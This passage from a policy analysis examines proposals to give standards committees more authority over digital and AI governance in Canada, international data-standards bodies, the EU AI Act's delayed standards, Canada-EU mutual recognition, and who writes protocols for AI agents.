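The sanctions would also work better in some fields than in others. A hospital can refuse to buy software that has lost its certification, and a bank can write the code into its contracts with suppliers. Social media users have no such bargaining power. Unless advertisers or app stores insisted on certification, a platform could lose very little by staying outside the code, so the code would have little influence over some of the companies Girard most wants it to cover.

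When he wrote, the council's members were still investigating whether there was enough support for even the first modules, and the task force was only an idea.

### Are committees faster than governments?

All three proposals rest on the claims that regulators are too slow for digital technology, that standards can protect people as well as regulations do, and that balanced committees can agree on the values behind the rules. If these claims are true, Canada would gain time and lose little by giving standards more authority.

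Good evidence supports the first claim. *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy*, an op-ed on TheFutureEconomy.ca that also recommends the New Approach for Canada, cites the federal regulations on secure electronic signatures as an example. The government meant them to encourage electronic commerce, but they prescribe technology that is now outdated and expensive to implement. The op-ed argues that they have become a barrier to the signatures they were supposed to promote.

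Standards committees can be slow too. Girard's estimate for DGSI was a year, but Ignacio Castro said at a 2023 session, summarized in Digital Watch's *Internet standards and human rights*, that technical standards usually take about three years from first draft to publication. He added that the process was becoming more complex as more countries and companies took part.

The European AI Act is a better test, because Girard cited it to MPs as an example of the New Approach. Before the law was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies for ten standards by April 2025, on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The standards bodies missed that deadline. Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December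 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In this case, the committees delayed the law. A Canadian committee would have fewer countries to satisfy and might well finish a narrow specification in a year. But Girard wants standards to cover subjects like risk, data quality and human oversight, which are hard to agree on in any country.

### Do standards protect people as well as regulations do?

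Girard told MPs that standards are "as efficient as regulations in achieving compliance with the law". Later in the hearing, when Kusie asked about the cost of regulation, he said he had seen few reports on results and that Ottawa kept concentrating on process. That is a fair criticism of the government, but it also applies to his own claim, because nobody can say that standards and regulations work equally well without measuring how well each works.

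Girard relies on the safety of physical goods as evidence. Canadian regulations and the codes they adopt refer to standards thousands of times, and people rarely worry that a new kettle will electrocute them. But much of that safety record comes from standards that governments made compulsory and inspectors enforced, so it supports Girard's plan for mandatory standards more than a voluntary code.

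Digital harms are also harder to identify and trace than electrical ones. Everyone agrees that an electric shock is bad, and an engineer can usually trace it to a fault in a particular appliance. But people disagree about whether a post is misinformation or legitimate opinion, and the damage may come from millions of users sharing it on a platform that is working as designed. An AI system may also change after its test, so its compliance with even a well-chosen requirement needs rechecking.

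According to Girard's history of the building code, builders in the 1920s faced a confusing set of new technologies, and their codes grew stricter as basic dangers receded. Digital codes might develop in the same way. But construction codes improved over decades, through repeated editions, so they are a poor model for anyone who needs protection from a product released this year.

### Who should choose the values?

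In his 2024 brief, Girard describes model codes as reflecting the values and priorities of the people who develop them, and he gives the drafters of the first modules the job of ranking those values. On online harms, they might have to weigh free expression against the safety of children. A committee was able to agree on such a question in the 1996 privacy code, but Parliament still decided whether to impose the result on everyone. A mandatory standard would gain legal force without Parliament making that second decision on its contents.

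The committee's membership therefore matters a great deal. Bachrach told Girard that labour groups often felt the government consulted them only after it had drafted a text. Girard answered that anyone can join a DGSI committee. Open membership is better than a closed process, but a union still has to find the staff time to take part, which a large company can do easily.

In his brief, Girard cites a 2015 United Nations study that identified 41 broad policy issues around the internet, and he blames them on the lack of meaningful participation by regulators and civil society in digital standards. The European Union funds groups that represent consumers and workers in standards work. Canada would need to do something similar before it could rely on committees to speak for the public.

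Access to the finished text is another problem. Standards bodies sell copies to pay for their work, so a small company might have to buy the rules it must obey. The Statutory Instruments Act requires a regulator to ensure that an incorporated document is "accessible", though not that it is free, and nobody can be punished under a document that was not accessible to them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to release standards on toy safety to two non-profit groups, reasoning that such standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. Canada could buy the rights to binding standards and publish them, but the government would have to replace the income that now supports the committees.

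The objection about parliamentary control is strong in principle, though Parliament's current control over regulations may be weaker than it sounds. The Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, which Senator Woo co-chairs, can force a change. In June 2024 it issued a notice of disallowance against a set of firearms records regulations, and the government completed their repeal that year. Other cases move slowly, and in February 2026 the committee was still pursuing five problems with a set of health regulations from 2018. Its lawyer also reminded members that they examine the legality and procedure of regulations, not the underlying policy.

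Making standards statutory instruments could slightly increase this committee's work, because the Act automatically refers every statutory instrument to it, while a standard that a regulation only cites gets no separate referral. The members could then ask whether a minister had the authority to order a standard on hiring software. Their mandate would not cover whether the standard defined fairness correctly, because that is a question of policy.

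## Canada's part in setting international standards

Canadian software has to work with systems built in other countries, so a standard that binds companies only in Canada solves part of the problem at best. Girard raised this issue in his first CIGI brief, in December 2018, writing that Canadian technology companies had for decades adapted to rules that tech giants set through US-led consortia and open-source platforms. He wrote that Canada had almost no capacity to develop such standards itself, and warned that the same could happen with big data.

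### From a shortage of standards to a roadmap

Girard proposed a "standards collaborative" that would draw up a roadmap of the standards Canada needed for big data analytics. In the summer of 2019, the Standards Council of Canada set up a very similar group, the Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, which brought together more than 220 people from government, industry, universities, civil society, Indigenous organizations and standards bodies. In 2021 they produced the *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap*, with 35 recommendations to carry out over five years.

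Girard's brief may not have prompted the collaborative. The SCC credits the Digital Charter, a set of federal principles for the digital economy launched in May 2019. It took its method from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which had developed that method over 15 years. Girard had left the SCC only in 2018, so he may have been proposing something his former colleagues already had in mind. Three of the collaborative's four working groups covered nearly the same topics as the segments of his data value chain, in nearly the same words. Ideas evidently passed between Girard and the SCC, but the overlap doesn't show in which direction.

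The collaborative's three case studies covered community health data, digital identity and open banking, and food supply chains. The clearest example came from early in the pandemic, when health regions had no standard codes for protective equipment, so Canada could deliver equipment but could not specify exactly which type they needed. A committee could write a common list of codes without settling any argument about values.

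Girard had described a shortage of standards, but in the roadmap the collaborative worried that so many bodies were now writing digital standards that the results would confuse people. That makes picking the right committees more important for a country with a limited number of experts.

### A task force for data

Girard next proposed a new international body, the Data Standards Task Force, in his January 2020 CIGI paper *Standards for digital cooperation*. That August, he developed the idea in *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (Girard 2020) and explained why he had given up on the United Nations. A UN panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma had acknowledged the lack of global data standards but had not recommended a new body to write them. Girard partly blamed the rivalry between the United States and China. The Americans were withdrawing from international standards committees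 while China gained influence in them.

He modelled the task force on the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open group of engineers that writes many of the internet's basic protocols. His task force would have a mandate to write interoperability standards, so that an organization could use data collected on someone else's platform. It would also have a mandate to write governance standards on matters such as ownership, privacy, where organizations keep data and how they use automated decisions.

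The internet model suits the first mandate much better. Engineers can use a test to check whether a protocol lets two machines exchange data correctly, but not to decide how long a company should be allowed to keep someone's medical records. Girard recognized that this work needed other people, and wanted governments, industry, civil society and academics on the committees. That would make the committees more representative, but also more like the traditional ones whose slowness he was trying to avoid.

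He also wanted some of the standards to be "evergreen", updated whenever the technology changed instead of reviewed every five years. In a condensed version of the paper for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, Girard (2020) also favoured machine-readable standards, which would help software keep up with the changes. Such updates are sensible for a data format, but for a privacy rule they could mean that a company certified in the spring no longer complied by the fall, and every participating government would have to review each update or trust the committee.

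The ultimate aim was a "single data zone", in which trustworthy data could move freely between countries with similar values. Girard thought Canada could start this zone through its existing trade agreements with the United States and Mexico, the European Union or the Pacific countries. The EU agreement, for example, already provides for talks on spam, online fraud and identity verification, and he suggested using those talks to discuss data standards.

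### Two other designs

Other CIGI authors had proposed international bodies in 2019. Aaronson and Leblond (2020), in *A Plurilateral “Single Data Area” Is the Solution to Canada’s Data Trilemma*, argued that a country can have only two of three things at once: data that flows freely across borders, a separate national system of data protection, and a high level of public trust. If Canada lets health records go to a country with weaker privacy law, patients may lose trust, but blocking the transfer means data no longer flows freely. Canada can have both trust and free flow only by sharing rules with the other country, which means giving up its separate system. An International Data Standards Board would write the shared rules.

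Robert Fay, then CIGI's director of global economy, proposed a Digital Stability Board in *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (2019). He modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created during the financial crisis to coordinate reform. The three designs differ mainly in how much power they would give the new body.

| Proposed body | Members | Powers | Funding |
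|---|---|---|---|
| Data Standards Task Force (Girard) | Countries with similar values | Write standards and keep them current | Permanent funding |
| International Data Standards Board (Leblond and Aaronson) | Canada, the EU, Japan and the US at first | Write standards and monitor compliance; members could restrict data flows to a country that failed | Financial help for countries willing to adopt the standards |
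| Digital Stability Board (Fay) | Countries that choose to join | Coordinate standards and policies, assess risks and advise | Member countries, donations and contributions in kind |

Leblond argued for the stronger board in a chapter of CEPR's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*. The Financial Stability Board has a small staff and mostly coordinates other organizations, such as the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks. Leblond thought data needed its own version of the Basel Committee more than it needed a coordinator.

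The financial bodies also show how voluntary standards can be enforced. The international organization of securities regulators wanted its members to sign an agreement on sharing information, which required many of them to change their laws. In 2010 it decided to put members that hadn't applied to sign on a watch list, and later it offered them technical help. It then took away the voting rights of those that still hadn't signed and suspended them from its committees. This pressure worked on regulators that valued their membership, but a data board would have less influence over a government that didn't much want to join.

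Fay's board would attract members more easily because it would require less of them. Its funding is a weakness, though. The platforms would sit on its working groups, and taking part would count as a contribution in kind, so companies could help fund a body meant to assess the risks they create. Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, later proposed placing the board under the G20 and said it would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms, which they expected the companies to resist.

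The proposals overlap more than the table shows. Girard endorsed Fay's board in an essay in the same 2019 collection. Fay and Medhora cited Girard's call for a new body with permanent funding, and suggested that their board begin with a working group on digital standards. Outside CIGI, Lamy and Liebhaberg also supported the idea in *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems*.

Girard and Leblond disagreed more sharply over trade agreements. Girard saw them as a way to start, while Leblond thought they were the wrong place to govern data. The Pacific agreement lets a country restrict data transfers for a "legitimate public policy objective", but there are no agreed international standards for judging what is legitimate, so a panel of three people would have to decide. Leblond expected governments to avoid bringing such cases. If they did, the agreement would do little to keep data moving.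 His argument is persuasive, and implies that countries need to agree on standards before a trade agreement can make much use of them.

### Why nobody built them

None of the three bodies appears to exist in late 2026. In April 2022 the United States, Canada and five Asian governments set up a forum to promote an existing privacy certification, which 49 companies then held. Leblond (2022), in *Is the New US-Led Data Privacy Forum Just Another Noodle*, saw the forum as a rival to European privacy law and still urged the Americans and Europeans to create either his board or Fay's.

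That rivalry probably hurt Girard's task force and Leblond and Aaronson's board the most, since both depended on countries with similar values. The EU treats privacy as a fundamental right, while the United States has preferred to leave platforms alone, so any common standard strict enough for the EU would have required large changes in US policy. Fay's board was open to countries with different values and would have let each adapt the common principles, but world leaders still had to agree to set it up.

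In *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement*, Leblond and Camilleri (2025) proposed that Canada and the EU form the single area first and let other countries join later. In six years, the number of proposed founders had fallen from four to two, and Leblond had come to accept a trade agreement as the way to create the area. Canada's privacy law is a problem even for this smaller plan. Personal data now moves easily from Europe to Canadian companies because the EU considers the law adequate, but Leblond and Camilleri warned that Canada could lose that status because Ottawa has repeatedly failed to modernize it.

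### Connecting other countries' rules

Canada's attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, also failed. The bill would have placed duties on companies responsible for high-impact AI systems and left much of the detail to regulations. It died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argued in June 2026 that Canada should help connect the rules larger economies have already written, rather than simply try again with general rules of its own. A company that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans has to accept European rules, but it can ignore a market as small as Canada's. More than 98% of Canadian technology firms are small or very small, and few can afford staff to deal with several sets of requirements. Stevenson and da Mota would keep Canadian rules for specific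 needs, such as online harms, Indigenous data rights and banking.

They suggest three ways to do it. Under mutual recognition, an assessment done in one country would count in another. In a joint sandbox, a company would test its system under several countries' rules at once, with regulators watching. Shared templates would let a company describe its system once, in a document that several regulators accept.

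The evidence that compliance costs hold companies back is thin. The head of Canvass AI, a Toronto company, told a World Trade Organization committee that complying with different countries' rules was among its largest costs. Stevenson and da Mota also cite a study in which only a third of the high-potential start-ups founded by Canadians and launched in 2024 still had their headquarters in Canada. But founders also move to be near investors and customers, so the study can't show how many left because of regulation.

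They wrongly describe the EU AI Act as "now fully in force", with binding duties for high-risk systems. The act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Under the original timetable, the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products would not start until August 2027, and the European Commission had already proposed delaying all the high-risk duties because the standards were late.

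The mistake affects the argument because Canada has more time to influence the European system than Stevenson and da Mota imply. But it can't arrange recognition of assessments until Europe finishes writing the technical criteria for them.

### A test case in the Canada-EU trade agreement

Mutual recognition already exists for some physical goods. The trade agreement between Canada and the EU, most of which has applied since 2017, includes a protocol on conformity assessment. A qualified Canadian body can test certain products against European requirements, and European authorities accept the result. European bodies can do the same for goods going to Canada.

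The protocol saves a manufacturer from paying for a second round of testing abroad, but it doesn't make Canadian and European rules equivalent. A Canadian machine still has to meet European requirements to be sold in Europe. Stevenson and da Mota seem to hope for more when they write that a company complying with European or South Korean rules has already demonstrated values Canada shares.

This arrangement could cover AI in some cases. The protocol applies to machinery, toys and electrical equipment, among other goods, and the EU AI Act lets assessment bodies from countries with a suitable agreement do the checks it requires. A Canadian laboratory might therefore one day certify the AI in an industrial robot for sale in Europe. The original product list left out medical devices, so Canada and the EU would have to extend it before a Canadian laboratory could do the same for an AI heart monitor.

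The protocol would make almost no difference for a hiring tool. The AI Act lets the suppliers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess themselves, so a Canadian body would have no outside test to take over. The small software firms that Stevenson and da Mota worry about would benefit more from shared templates, which would reduce the paperwork they have to do themselves. Templates would also be easier to arrange, since regulators could agree on a common form without changing what the law requires.

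Canada would also need to offer Europe something in return. Without a general AI law, it has no general system of AI assessments for Europe to recognize, though it does have regulators for fields such as medical devices and banking. Leblond and Camilleri suggest a more practical step, a common certification process for cybersecurity products sold in both markets. If that worked, the two governments could try the same approach with AI.

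### What Canada has now

Canada is in a better position than it was in 2018. It is a full voting member of SC 42, the AI subcommittee that took up Canada's proposal for ISO/IEC 42001. Each member country has one vote, so Canada has the same formal weight as the United States or China despite its much smaller market. However, votes matter less than having enough experts to write drafts and attend meetings year after year.

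Canada has spent little on AI standards. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)*, the 2021 federal budget gave the SCC $8.6 million over five years for this work, or about $1.7 million a year. The SCC has sought projects to fund through a public call, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Standardization Strategies and Tools*, with contracts of about 12 months. In 2023 it extended its data collaborative to cover AI. In May 2025 it opened an online hub with Statistics Canada to help people, especially in small companies, find and understand the relevant standards. The hub is a reasonable response to the confusion the roadmap described, but it won't add Canadians to international committees.

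Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It includes a promise to renew the SCC program's funding to "shape global AI standards" and support testing and certification. The original five years of funding had ended in March.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) also commits the government to aligning standards with trusted partners. Eleven of the 20 economic and defence partnerships Canada signed in the previous year cover AI in some form. Aligning standards this way is close to what Stevenson and da Mota want, but another commitment could work against it. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the government plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy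 products. The program could help Canadian companies sell abroad if Ottawa bases it on international standards and persuades other countries to accept the results, but companies will have to pay for an additional certificate if Ottawa designs its own criteria.

### Who writes the rules for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, are a good test of Girard's 2018 warning. An agent that books a trip has to connect to airlines, calendars and payment services, so its developers need common protocols. American companies wrote the best-known ones. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside tools and data, and in 2025 Google released a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. In February 2026, the US government's standards institute,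 NIST, began an initiative on agent standards, partly to strengthen American leadership in the field.

Girard largely predicted this, including the consortia and the open-source platforms. The capacity Canada built after 2018 did not change who acted first. DGSI has sought recognition in the United States. That could bring Canadian work closer to where companies are making these decisions, but recognition alone wouldn't get an American developer to adopt it.

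The consequences are less clearly bad than the warning suggests. The protocols are free to use, and they let a small Canadian company connect its product to many AI systems without negotiating with each supplier. Canadian companies can also help write them. In January 2026, Google introduced a protocol for shopping through AI agents that it had developed with Ottawa-based Shopify. Shopify had a say because many online shops run on its software, an advantage few other Canadian firms have.

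Girard's concern is more serious when a protocol affects people who had no part in writing it. An agent's designers have to decide how the agent proves whom it is acting for, when it must ask before spending money and what records it keeps if something goes wrong. Once thousands of companies have built products around those choices, a Canadian privacy commissioner or a committee of SC 42 will find them hard to change.
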